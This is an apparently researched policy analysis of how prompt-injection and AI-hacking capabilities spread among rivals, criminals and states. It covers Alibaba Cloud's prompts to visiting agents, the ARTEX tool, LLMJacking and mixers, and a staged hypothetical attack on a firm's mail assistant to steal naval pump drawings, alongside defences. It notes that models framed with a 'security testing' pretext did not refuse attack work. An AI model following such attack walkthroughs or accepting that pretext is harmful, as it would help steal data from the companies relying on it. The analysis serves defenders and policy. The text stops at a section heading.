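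The tools' promoters encourage that view. Microsoft traced the practice to free software, including ready-made code for such buttons, which promoters advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory". The software inserts a prepared request and doesn't search for better ones. But companies already pay people to test which wording brings more visitors from search engines. If a marketing agency tested hundreds of planted requests on popular assistants and kept the most successful, it would be running automated attack discovery, perhaps without anyone there thinking of it as an attack.

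### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to visiting agents

A company can also put instructions where AI agents using its services will read them. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a developer's December 2026 report that Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool, which customers use to manage their rented computers, had returned instructions addressed to his AI agent. After about an hour of normal use, some requests began to fail, and the tool returned a long block of English text instead of the usual answer. The text contained a request for the user's login name and email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's model, tools, current task and instructions.

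Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that it had sent the text. It said the agent's rapid requests had triggered a measure against automated abuse, meant to separate suspicious traffic from ordinary use. It promised to stop sending such measures as prompts and to act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use.

The explanation is plausible, since cloud companies have to deal with automated abuse, but it doesn't explain everything. The developer got the same text from a single request, as long as it carried the tool's exact identifying label, although his earlier hour of heavy use may have caused his account to be flagged. Another user couldn't reproduce the behaviour, and there is no evidence that any agent handed over the information.

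This was an attempt at indirect prompt injection, whatever its purpose. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, so it could benefit from knowing which models and instructions its customers' agents use. No published evidence shows that it wanted the information for that reason. An abuse-prevention team and a competitor's research team could send exactly the same questions, and a customer could not tell which team had sent them.

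### What the law deters

American trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids obtaining such information by improper means, such as misrepresentation, but allows reverse engineering, such as taking apart a pump to see how it works. Extracting a chatbot's instructions resembles both improper means and reverse engineering in some ways.

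Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, asks whether instructions can still be a trade secret if the model gives them out freely. OpenEvidence could answer that it had trained its model to withhold the instructions and had let only a handful of employees see them. In March 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reported that the trade-secret claim was the one that most interested lawyers and law professors, but OpenEvidence dropped it seven months later.

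Even a clear theft can be hard to prove. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* examines how xAI could ever have shown that OpenAI used the secrets xAI accused it of taking through former employees. Pellworth would face a similar problem if a rival's chatbot began giving suspiciously similar advice about seals, because both chatbots might have learned it from the same public manuals.

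The xAI case also suggests a cheaper method, which is to hire a competitor's staff. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that in June the judge dismissed the suit for the second time, because asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. A rival that wants to know how Pellworth prices its bids could hire one of Pellworth's sales managers. The manager would still have to keep Pellworth's secrets, but would bring years of experience that the rival could not get from a mail assistant.

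Computer-misuse law may be the greater threat to a rival, since the claim under that law survived in the Doximity case. Pathway had argued that the law does not apply to a public website. That argument would be stronger for a chatbot that anyone can use than for one behind a registration form, and very weak for a private mail assistant. Pellworth would therefore improve its legal position, as well as its security, by making visitors log in before the chatbot looks up an order.

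### Discovery and reputation

A rival has reason to fear a lawsuit even if it might win, because each side can demand the other's documents in a process called discovery. Those documents could include the message in which a manager asked someone to get Pellworth's price list. According to Pathway, OpenEvidence wanted Pathway's source code and internal communications, and wanted its products destroyed.

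Suing is risky for the victim too. OpenEvidence kept its instructions out of the complaint, but it would probably have had to show them to Pathway's lawyers eventually to prove that they were secret and valuable. It also faced counterclaims, and Law360's case summary, *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025), reports that two rivals accused it of using the courts for "deceit, harassment and defamation". A company that doesn't want customers to know its chatbot can be tricked may block the attacker's account and say nothing.

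The harm to an accused company's reputation may also be modest. Doximity announced that it was buying Pathway about six months after OpenEvidence accused Pathway of hacking. The accusation may have lowered the price, but it didn't prevent the sale. A rival caught using an email to steal a shipyard's confidential bid would probably suffer far more damage, because its own customers would wonder what else it had read.

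An invented example shows how strong that deterrent could be. Suppose a contract would bring a rival $500,000 in profit, and reading Pellworth's bid would raise the rival's chance of winning from 30% to 50%. The bid is then worth $100,000 to it. If a planted email has a 5% chance of obtaining the bid, the attempt is worth $5,000 on average. If exposure would cost $2 million in legal fees and lost customers, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below

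$5,000 / $2,000,000 = 0.25%

If search software raised the chance of success to 20%, this limit would rise to 1%, still very low for a company whose employees can be questioned under oath. A gang that stole the same bid to sell it would have much less to lose.

### Intermediaries and testing tools

A rival can try to lower its chance of exposure by hiring someone else. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developers reached Claude through commercial services that resell access, because Anthropic does not sell to companies in China. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

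The resellers gave the three developers access and cover, but Anthropic still named all three, with what it called high confidence. The developers' main protection is being in China, where an American company would struggle to enforce a judgment. The measures Anthropic announced were better detection, stricter checks on new accounts and sharing information with other companies.

A pump maker that hired a "market research" firm to obtain Pellworth's bid would get less protection. A court could demand the firm's contract, invoices and emails about what the client wanted. The firm might also keep a copy of the bid or threaten to reveal who paid for it. An intermediary is more useful for conduct that is merely embarrassing, such as questioning a public chatbot, because the client can plausibly claim it asked only for a product comparison.

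A company with its own chatbot has good reason to own software that attacks chatbots, since it can use it for testing, so owning it isn't evidence of an attack on a rival. Using it on a competitor's public chatbot, where the company could see every reply, would add little extra expense. Pellworth's records might show thousands of strange questions in one night, but not whether they came from a rival, a security researcher or a curious student. A rival would therefore most plausibly use search software against a public chatbot, to extract its instructions or the data behind it. Such an attack would bring the rival the least benefit, but also the least harm if discovered.

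## How could the capability spread, and what slows it?

A company that tests its own chatbot may already have software that it could use to attack a competitor's. Most other adversaries would have to get theirs from somebody else. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from those who first had it to others, and the parts of this capability would spread at different speeds. An attack text can be sent by email and works for anyone who copies it, but a change to the target can suddenly make it useless. Software that searches for attacks stays useful for longer, but whoever runs it also needs a capable model and a way to tell which attempts worked. Skill spreads most slowly, because people have to learn it through practice or bring it from another job.

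### Published research and open-source tools

Once researchers publish the code for a search method online, anyone can download it the same day. States and their contractors gain first, because they employ people who can make research code work on a real product. Criminals mostly wait for someone else to package the code, but the wait can be short. In April 2026 Sophos saw a forum member recommend Metatron, a free testing assistant that runs an AI model on the user's own computer. The post encouraged other members to explore how criminals could use legitimate tools of this kind.

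Old knowledge can also become more useful once a model can apply it. The Chinese platform WooYun collected reports of security flaws between 2010 and 2016. Somebody later condensed more than 85,000 of them into a free add-on for Claude, and Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen hackers experimenting with it. The add-on gives the model examples to reason from, so it examines code more like an experienced tester. AutoPI's published catalogue of injection techniques could serve the same purpose for attacks on AI systems, and using it would take much less work than reading the papers behind it.

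### The withdrawal of ARTEX

ARTEX is a free hacking tool that runs on AI agents. A developer known as Autumn-27 published it on 26 July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of attacks (YAC News, *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says*, 2026). On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers were still using it.

Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints much of the bureau's alert. An ARTEX user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the software divides the work among specialised agents, which turn it into commands with little further help. ARTEX has no model of its own and can use Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi. The DeepSeek Flash models were the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators analysed. The FBI attributes this to the models' balance of ability and low cost, and to the absence of visible refusals when the user presented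 the work as security testing.

Attackers were using ARTEX by August, at most five weeks after its release. Financially motivated attackers used it against South Korean financial institutions and stole personal information on about 67,000 people. Another attack, on ConnectWise's cloud backup service, led to attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 customers' accounts. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft attributed that attack to Chinese state-backed hackers. Thieves and a state-backed group were therefore both using the same free software within four months of its release.

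In a statement on 8 October, Autumn-27 denied any connection with the attacks and described ARTEX as a tool for learning, research and authorised testing. The statement also announced that the project would receive no more updates and would become closed source. But existing copies kept working, and other people had already made their own versions, known as forks. One fork is billed as continuously maintained, and another is an English translation. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, sorted 184 samples into 11 families built on the same core. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports that attackers used one renamed fork to search for passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud. ARTEX also has a paid edition, ARTEX PRO, but neither the FBI nor Google has named its seller.

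After the withdrawal, downloaders had to trust strangers' copies. One package, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. In early November, researchers found 62 internet-facing installations of this package but no public report that anyone had used the backdoor. A careful criminal would have to inspect the code or pay someone to do it, which slows the spread a little.

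It is hard to say how many attackers use ARTEX. The security company Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet in early November. The FBI thinks the number of installations is much higher, since many would be behind firewalls, but some presumably belong to authorised testers and researchers. The security company Wiz also reported rapid growth that month. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes "explosive growth" in successful attacks by AI agents, though Wiz sells protection against them. Some of the alarm went beyond the evidence. The FBI's alert coincided with outages at Microsoft 365, American airports and several banks, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found nothing to connect them with the tool.

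### How far ARTEX is a guide to attacks on models

ARTEX attacked ordinary computers and accounts, so its history is only a partial guide to software that misdirects AI systems. Three things would probably be the same: an author who withdrew the software could not recall the copies, states and criminals could use the same version, and they could connect it to a different model if one developer blocked them.

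An ARTEX agent can try a password on a live server, learn at once whether it worked, and then try another. These attempts set off alarms, but the FBI warns that the attack may be over before defenders can coordinate a response. An attacker would get equally quick feedback from Pellworth's customer chatbot but not from its mail assistant, so a free tool for attacking models would probably do most of its early damage to public chatbots.

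An automated tool for attacking chatbots might not take long to build. ARTEX already turns a goal into a series of attempts, and a developer could give its agents another tool that sends messages to a chatbot and scores the replies. The FBI warns that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. An old chatbot that still had access to Pellworth's order records would be a similar target.

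### Open-weight models

Automated searches usually need a model to write the attacks. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where no developer can see the requests, which suits both a secretive intelligence agency and a gang whose accounts keep getting closed. However, the best models are not available to download.

The research organisation Epoch AI has measured this disadvantage for hacking. Barry estimated on 16 October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index, matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested slightly older open-weight models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them level with closed models released four to seven months before them, a smaller gap than the six to ten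 months it measured through most of 2025. The gap in general ability is shorter still. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December.

These figures may be a poor guide to attacks on AI systems. AISI used specific hacking tasks and simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A model can do well on these tests but be unable to write a sentence in a supplier's email that another model will mistake for an instruction, and the reverse is also possible.

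An attacker may not need a leading model. PISmith's small attacker model beat a target trained to resist injection. The criminals and spies who used ARTEX could have connected it to Claude or GPT, but mostly chose cheaper models. For many attacks there may therefore be no delay, because a good enough model is already public.

Strong targets are harder to attack. GPT-5 wrote much more effective injections than GPT-5-mini did, so it matters how the attacker's model compares with the target's. Suppose Pellworth always rents the latest closed model and a gang always downloads the best open one. Both models improve every few months, but the gang stays about half a year behind. It is unknown whether that gap is enough to protect Pellworth, because the index compares how well models attack ordinary systems, not how well they would fool each other.

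Open-weight models also refuse less. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. A lower refusal rate could matter as much as ability, since refusals spoiled many of GPT-5-mini's attempts to write injections. The Decoder reports that open models are also much cheaper to run.

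### Stolen and pooled accounts

Attackers who want a better model than they can download often use someone else's account. A program that uses a rented model sends an access key with each request so that the developer can bill the right account. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the account holder's expense, a practice known as "LLMJacking". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims who lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to fraudulent cloud bills.

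*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes a division of work between criminals who break into companies and take their keys and others who run "LLM mixers", services that pool stolen access from many victims and rent it to subscribers. A mixer called Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it presents as the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers think Jet Night can make a profit only by using stolen keys.

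One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, or almost $2 a call. At that price, the 15,000 queries needed to train an attacker like PISmith would cost about $30,000. A $60 subscription to stolen access would remove most of this expense, so it is most valuable to small groups that could not otherwise afford to practise on expensive models.

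Stolen access is also unreliable. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims noticed the theft and cancelled their keys. An outage like this might interrupt a search that runs for days. A dishonest seller could also substitute a cheaper model, and the buyer would spend a week perfecting attacks on the wrong model. Sophos saw two sellers with no history on the forums advertise access to several models. Other members soon endorsed them, but Sophos did not test what they were selling.

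A group can also pool accounts, which it may have opened itself rather than stolen. A relay program spreads requests across them, so no single account shows the whole operation. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a China-linked group, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, using free relay software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Another group tried to use a public script that opens premium accounts and cancels them immediately. Here too, the groups relied on software that other people had published.

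Stolen access can even pay for its own replacement. Amazon reported in November that groups linked to China had used ARTEX to steal keys to AI models, and that the stolen keys paid for the models that searched for more. Such an operation keeps growing only if each key leads on average to more than one new key before its owner cancels it. If a key pays for scanning *v* sites a day and lasts *d* days, and one site in *m* yields a working key, then each key leads to

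R = vd / m

new keys. With invented figures of 2,000 sites a day, two days and one site in 3,000, R is about 1.3 and the operation grows by a third with each round. If companies cancelled stolen keys after one day instead of two, R would be about 0.7 and the operation would shrink. Quick cancellation by ordinary companies could therefore do a lot to limit attackers' access to strong models. A low spending limit on each key would have the same effect.

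*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google expects theft of model access to grow, with criminals coming to prefer it to mining cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Less skilled thieves have talked customer-support chatbots into writing code for them instead of stealing access keys. If they could do this with Pellworth's chatbot, Pellworth would pay for the model use.

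### Testing firms, brokers and insiders

Companies pay security firms to attack their AI systems and report what works. A firm that had tested Pellworth's mail assistant would have the assistant's instructions, a working copy to practise on and a list of the attacks that got through, all of which would be hard for an outsider to obtain. An employee could take this material to a rival or a gang in an afternoon, and it would give them a better start than any published paper could. A state might get the same material by breaking into the testing firm, which would probably hold files on many other companies too.

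An employee who leaves without any files still takes what they have learned, such as which kinds of request a popular assistant handles badly and how to tell when an attack only appears to have worked. Spreading the capability this way is slow, hard to prevent and usually legal. Contractors and rival companies would benefit more than street-level criminals because they can pay good salaries.

The capability can also spread through leaks from attackers. McCarthy and Ramati reconstructed one intrusion from both sides because the operator's logs had become public, and code from the TeamPCP attacks leaked. Secrecy within a gang therefore does little to slow the spread, and a gang has no legal way to protect its software from a former member.

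Exploit brokers buy ways of breaking into phones, browsers and other products and resell them, often to governments. Brokers could also deal in prompt injections, but these would be awkward to sell. The buyer wants proof that an attack works, and a seller who shows the text has given it away. The seller could demonstrate the attack on a test copy of the product without revealing the wording, but the buyer would still worry that the supplier might soon update the model and stop the attack working. A broker would probably do better to sell a service, in which the customer names a product and pays for a new attack whenever the old one stops working. The most likely customers would be governments with money but few specialists of their own.

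### Attacks copied from a victim's records

A prompt injection leaves its text with the victim. If someone emails a hidden instruction to Pellworth, anyone who can read the mailbox can copy it, including a later intruder. A second group usually has to spend some effort understanding malware before adapting it, but can simply read an injection written in plain English. Even a meaningless string found by gradient search can be reused by someone who doesn't know why it works.

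UAC-0099 may already have copied its nuclear-weapons text from criminal malware, which would have taken a few minutes, though it may have thought of the trick independently.

Copying helps unskilled attackers most, since they get a working attack without having to develop it. But they don't get the software that found the attack text, so they can't replace the text when it stops working. They may also have no suitable target. An instruction to forward a file called "shipyard bids" won't work on a business that has no such file, so the copier has to notice which words depend on the victim.

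If Pellworth publishes the attack text to warn other companies, it also gives the text to attackers. Pellworth could instead send the text privately to its model supplier, which can test the attack and protect all its customers at once.

A security fix for ordinary software can reveal the weakness it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It turned fixes for six releases into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. An update to a closed model reveals much less, because outsiders can't compare the old weights with the new ones. But a prompt-injection filter with public code is exposed in the same way as Firefox, because an attacker can read what its developers changed.

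### How attacks go stale

An attack text can stop working because the supplier replaces the model, a filter learns to recognise the wording or the company rewrites its assistant's instructions. None of these has to be a response to the attack. The delay in reaching a new user therefore matters. If a text has the same chance of failing every day and lasts *L* months on average, the chance that it still works after a delay of *D* months is

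e^(−D/L)

The table applies this to invented average lifetimes of three months for an attack text and 18 months for search software.

| Delay before the new user gets it | Attack text still works | Search software still works |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| One month | 72% | 95% |
| Six months | 14% | 72% |
| One year | 2% | 51% |

On these figures, an attack text is worth copying from a mailbox within days but hardly worth buying after half a year. Software stays useful much longer, so it can spread slowly and still work. A year-old search method published by a research group may still help attackers, whereas the group's year-old attack texts would mostly be harmless to companies with up-to-date models.

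Many companies, however, do not keep their models up to date. Pellworth rents its models, so the supplier will eventually retire the old ones whether or not Pellworth acts. A competitor that runs its own copy of an open-weight model could leave it unchanged for years, and an attack that worked on it once would keep working. Criminals would then collect old attack texts and use them against the companies slowest to update, much as they do with old software flaws.

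Deployments also differ, even when they use the same model. A text that makes Pellworth's assistant send a file may fail at another company whose assistant can only read files. These differences slow the spread of finished attacks more than the spread of search software, which can adapt an attack's wording to each target.

The software needs reliable scoring to adapt anything, though, and an inexperienced user is likely to get this wrong. Someone who believed every success that a judge model reported would spend much of the search on attacks that did not work. The FBI reports that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex intrusions. That is plausible for ordinary systems, where a successful login is easy to recognise, but it would be premature to expect the same from a tool for attacking mail assistants. Cheaper computing lets a skilled user run more searches,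 but it doesn't solve the scoring problem for an unskilled user, who would get more false successes for the same money.

### Vetting customers and delaying releases

The developer of a closed model can stop casual misuse by checking who its customers are, but attackers can get round these checks. A thief who uses Pellworth's key looks like Pellworth, which has already passed the checks. Amazon found attackers using live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, and the same method might work on an AI company that checked customers by video call.

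Vetting works better for testing services that run on the seller's own computers, because the seller can ask for proof that the customer owns the target, watch what the customer does and close the account. The seller can do none of this once a customer has downloaded the software. ARTEX was free, so its author had no customers to check.

Staged release means giving a new capability to trusted users before everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview publicly because it could find and combine software flaws about as well as a highly skilled human researcher. At the same time it announced Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity initiative prompted by the model's abilities. If open-weight models trail by six to seven months, the delay would have been useful until October or early November.

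Uren (2026) thinks that progress in open-weight models has overtaken the debate about withholding models like Mythos (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). He agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that governments can no longer restrict AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users. But withholding a capability that will become public in six months is still worthwhile if defenders can repair many systems in that time. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the shrinking gap will leave defenders less time to prepare.

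How well defenders use the time is uncertain. In October 2026 researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) takes this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. His best guess was that more people and money were also going into repairs behind the scenes. If he was right, the warning still came early enough for only some companies.

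For attacks on AI systems, staged release could apply to the tools as well as the models. Researchers who had trained a strong attacker could give it to the developers of the affected models a few months before publishing it, so that the developers could train new models against it. This delay would be more useful than a similar one for ordinary software, because one updated model can protect thousands of companies without their having to do anything.

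### Prosecution, export rules and the Pall Mall Process

Prosecution deters people who have something to lose and live where the police can reach them. It strongly deters commercial rivals and employees who might sell their firm's secrets. It could also disrupt mixers like Jet Night, which have subscribers, payments and a public Telegram channel. State-linked groups have little to fear from prosecution at home.

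Prosecuting the people who write the tools would be harder. Autumn-27 presented ARTEX as software for authorised testing, and many security professionals use similar software every day. A court would probably want evidence that a developer had intended or assisted a particular crime. Strict liability would make prosecution easier, but it would also threaten the researchers whose tools companies rely on to test their defences.

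Export rules can require a company to get a licence before it sells hacking software abroad. The rules many countries coordinate through the Wassenaar Arrangement generally exempt software already in the public domain, so they do little to stop the spread of a tool that its author gives away. Even without that exemption, a licensing requirement could hardly stop someone from copying a paragraph of text or a public repository across a border. Export rules are more useful against a broker or testing firm with an office, a bank account and foreign government customers.

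The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024, deals with the same kind of seller. Governments, companies and researchers use it to discuss how states should buy, use and regulate commercial hacking tools, and its commitments are voluntary. The process could help if governments became the main customers for injection services, because they could refuse to buy from firms that also sold to abusive clients. It has little influence over a free tool like ARTEX or a criminal forum, and a government that wants the tools for spying can stay out.

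All these measures work best on channels that involve a company and a payment. Free software, downloaded models and copied texts involve neither, and they are also the fastest channels.

### Should researchers publish their attacks?

Researchers who publish attacks argue that secrecy mostly hurts defenders, because a capable state can develop its own methods while an ordinary company relies on published ones. Pellworth can't judge a supplier's claim that its assistant resists prompt injection unless someone has a strong attack to test it with. Without published attacks, companies might still trust the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Publication also lets other researchers check the results and developers train their models on the attacks.

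The usual reply is that a public tool can save attackers months of a skilled engineer's time, the most expensive part of the work. Before ARTEX existed, attackers already had most of what it offered, as separate scanners, models and scripts. Autumn-27 added a convenient way to use them together, and this seems to have been enough to attract both criminals and a state-backed group within weeks. Defenders may take months to act on a paper, and small companies may never read it.

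Both arguments are stronger for some kinds of publication than for others. A description of a weakness, with measured success rates, gives defenders most of what they need to choose a product. Working code helps them test the product, but it helps attackers more than the description does. A trained attacker model or a list of texts that work on current products is the most useful to a thief, and companies could get the same protection if these were given only to their suppliers. These differences favour publishing methods and results promptly, while giving suppliers the working attacks first.

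The compromise of publishing a method's description but delaying its code may not work for long. In the *Claudini* experiment, a coding agent combined published methods into better ones with little human help. If an agent could also rebuild missing code from a paper's description, withholding the code would be pointless, though a trained attacker model would still take time and money to reproduce. Researchers would then have to decide whether to withhold the description as well, which would hurt defenders much more than waiting a few months for the code.

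## What would an attack on a company's AI systems look like?

An attack on a company's AI systems would consist mostly of ordinary hacking and deception. The attackers have to choose the company, find out what it runs and get text or software inside, and a model might matter in only one or two of these steps. The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 followed this pattern, even though the thieves used one of Binance's own AI tools.

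Suppose a group wants the drawings of a pump that Pellworth makes for naval shipyards. The group could be a spy agency's hackers or a gang with a buyer, since the stages of the attack are much the same for both.

### Choosing the target

The group starts by listing companies that make pumps for warships. Shipyards and suppliers publicise their contracts, and a language model can search thousands of these pages in an afternoon. This saves clerical work, but someone who knows ships still has to decide which drawing is worth stealing. A gang that only wants money might not choose a target at all. It could send the same email to 5,000 companies and take an interest in Pellworth only if something came back.

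Pellworth can't stay off such lists, but it can limit what an attacker could gain from its AI systems. If it keeps the naval drawings in a store that the mail assistant can't open, no email can make the assistant send them. Narrow permissions cause little inconvenience here, because only a few engineers use these drawings and they know where to find them. A sales team that wanted the assistant to search ten years of bids would reasonably object more.

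### Finding out what it runs

Anyone can find the customer chatbot on Pellworth's website. The mail assistant and the coding agent are harder to find, but software suppliers publish customer case studies, job advertisements name the tools that new staff will use, and engineers describe their projects on professional networks. A program can collect all of this and make a reasonable guess at which products Pellworth has bought.

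The group will find it much harder to discover how Pellworth has set them up. For this attack, it needs to know whether the mail assistant can open shared files while handling outside mail, whether it can attach them to messages, whether it can send messages itself, and whether it can do so without an employee's approval. If each setting is either open or closed, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible configurations of the same product, and the simplest attack works only if all four settings are open.

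A group facing sixteen possible versions can start by guessing that Pellworth uses the supplier's defaults. Suppose the supplier ships the product with all four settings open, and 80% of customers leave any given setting alone. If customers decided about each setting independently, 0.8⁴, or 41%, would have all four open. The real share would probably be higher, because a company that never looks at one setting tends not to look at the others. The guess therefore has a fair chance of being right, and changing the defaults is an easy defence.

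An attacker might learn which options Pellworth has switched on faster by phoning than by guessing. The caller could pose as the supplier's support desk and ask Pellworth's IT staff, and a helpful technician might read the options out. Pellworth can train its staff to call back on a known number. It should also keep any mention of its internal systems out of the customer chatbot's instructions, since a visitor may be able to extract the instructions.

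### Rehearsing on a copy

The group next buys the same mail assistant for a fake company. It fills some mailboxes with invented emails, puts a fake drawing in the shared files and runs an automated search for an email that makes the assistant send out the drawing. Automation helps more here than at any other stage, because the software can reset the test setup after every attempt and check whether the drawing was sent, and nobody at Pellworth sees the failures.

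The copy will be tidier than the original. Real mailboxes hold years of forwarded messages, unfinished arguments and files with nearly identical names. The rehearsal has one drawing of the pump, but Pellworth might have forty versions, most of them obsolete. An email that worked on the copy could make the real assistant send the wrong version, or stop and ask the employee which one to use. The supplier might also update the model between the last rehearsal and the attack. More computing power would solve neither problem, but better information about Pellworth would help with the first. An earlier break-in or a talkative former employee would therefore be very valuable to the group.

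Pellworth can't see these rehearsals, but its supplier can. If a new customer has five employees and their mailboxes receive thousands of strange emails a night, it doesn't look like a normal business. The supplier can suspend the account or ask who is behind it. An attacker who practises with an open-weight model on their own computers avoids this scrutiny, but their copy of Pellworth's system will be less accurate.

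Pellworth can rehearse attacks with the same search software. Its security staff know the assistant's exact instructions, permissions and filters, so they should get better results than an outsider would. If they run the software after every change to the assistant, they will find some of the weaknesses before an attacker does. They should then limit what the assistant can do, because blocking one successful wording doesn't block the others.

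### Getting text in front of the assistant

The email arrives from the hijacked mailbox of a real company that sells seals to Pellworth. It discusses a late delivery and contains the instruction that the group rehearsed. Nothing happens until an employee asks the assistant for something that makes it read the message, which might take an hour or never happen. Software can send many versions at different times of day, but it can't make a buyer ask the assistant about seals, and every extra copy gives a spam filter or an employee another chance to notice the attack.

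An attacker wouldn't have to wait to attack the customer chatbot, and could use a program to send it hundreds of messages a night. The coding agent is somewhere in between. It reads bug reports, and if Pellworth lets it work through the queue overnight, it will reach a planted report without any employee asking about it.

The best defence at this stage is to separate untrusted content from the tools. Pellworth could use two models. One would read outside mail, have no tools and fill in a form with fields such as the sender, order number and delivery date. The other would have the tools but see only the form. A planted instruction to send a drawing would never reach the model that could carry it out, because no field would hold it. The fields have to be strict, because a box for "other comments" could carry the instruction through.

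This arrangement makes the assistant less useful. An employee could ask when the seals will arrive, but couldn't tell the assistant to read the supplier's email and deal with it. In a looser version, one model reads everything but loses access to shared files from the moment it opens an outside email until the employee starts a new conversation. That would stop the theft of the drawing and still allow plenty of ordinary work. It wouldn't protect secrets in the mailbox itself, such as a bid attached to a message.

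### Using the assistant's permissions

If the instruction works, the assistant searches the shared files, opens a drawing and attaches it to a reply. It does this every day under the employee's login, so a system that checks only who is acting will find nothing wrong. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a South Korean lawyer who wrote about the Binance theft in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, argues that companies should also check whether the action belongs to a task they have allowed. Lee recommends separate permissions for viewing and changing records, and for drafting and sending messages. Lee also wants companies to limit what the system can open and where it can send things, because telling the model to ignore outside instructions isn't enough, and these limits keep the damage small even if someone fools the model.

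Pellworth could let the assistant send files only to people the employee already writes to. That would stop a stranger but not this group, which controls a familiar supplier's mailbox. A rule that the assistant can never attach anything from the naval folder would stop both.

The group also cannot steer the assistant after sending the email. An intruder with a stolen login who opens the wrong folder can close it and try another, but someone who plants an instruction has to anticipate that mistake when writing it. Rehearsing on the copy helps, but only with surprises that the copy contains.

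Pellworth could require an employee to approve each of the assistant's actions. If 600 employees each approved 40 actions a day, at five seconds each, approvals would take 33 hours of staff time a day, and people who click "yes" that often soon stop reading. If only files leaving the company needed approval, perhaps two a day for each employee, the total would fall to an hour and 40 minutes, and requests would be rare enough to get some attention. Each request should show the actual file name and address rather than the assistant's description, because a misdirected assistant might describe the theft as a routine reply.

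Approval and filtering can also miss the same attacks. Suppose a filter stops 90% of planted emails and employees reject 80% of the requests that planted emails lead to. If the two failed independently, 2% of attacks would get past both. But the emails that pass the filter look the most like normal business, so employees will also find them the hardest to recognise. If employees reject only half of the resulting requests, 5% of attacks succeed. Limiting the assistant's permissions doesn't have this weakness, because the assistant can't use a permission it doesn't have, however convincing the email is.

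An assistant that has lost its permission to send mail can still leak data. Some programs load pictures from outside addresses when they display a model's answer, and the request for a picture can carry data. Pellworth would also have to block these requests, or buy an assistant whose supplier already does.

### Taking data, money or a foothold

After a drawing is stolen, the email is still in the mailbox, and a good log records what the assistant read, which tools it used and who approved the action. Logging doesn't prevent the first theft, but it lets Pellworth find out what it lost and prevent the next one. Somebody has to notice the theft first, which is hard to do because in a log it looks like an employee answering a supplier. Pellworth could add a decoy file with a tempting name that nobody has reason to open, and set an alarm to go off if it is opened.

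Lee warns companies not to unnecessarily store personal data or trade secrets in these logs. A log that kept a copy of every document the assistant opened could be a better target than any single mailbox.

Taking money is harder because none of Pellworth's systems can make a payment. A thief could get the mail assistant to draft a message announcing a supplier's new bank details, or to summarise a false invoice as one that the buyer had already checked. Someone in the accounts department would still have to pay, so the thief would still need to deceive a person, with the assistant's help. Phoning the supplier before changing any bank details would stop most of this.

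The group would probably try to gain a foothold, a lasting way into the network, through the coding agent. Once a malicious package is running on a developer's machine, the rest is an ordinary intrusion. Automation becomes very useful again at this stage because tools like ARTEX can try passwords and explore servers without waiting for a person. Pellworth can limit this risk by running the coding agent in an isolated environment that is wiped after each task, with no keys to other systems and a short list of approved packages.

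An assistant with a memory could give the group a weaker foothold. If the assistant stored a planted instruction as a fact about the employee, the instruction could keep working after someone deleted the email, so the cleanup has to include the assistant's memory. Lee also recommends a "kill switch", a procedure for cutting off an AI system and withdrawing its permissions at once. At Pellworth, the switch would help only if someone on duty at three in the morning had the authority to use it.

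### The Binance theft

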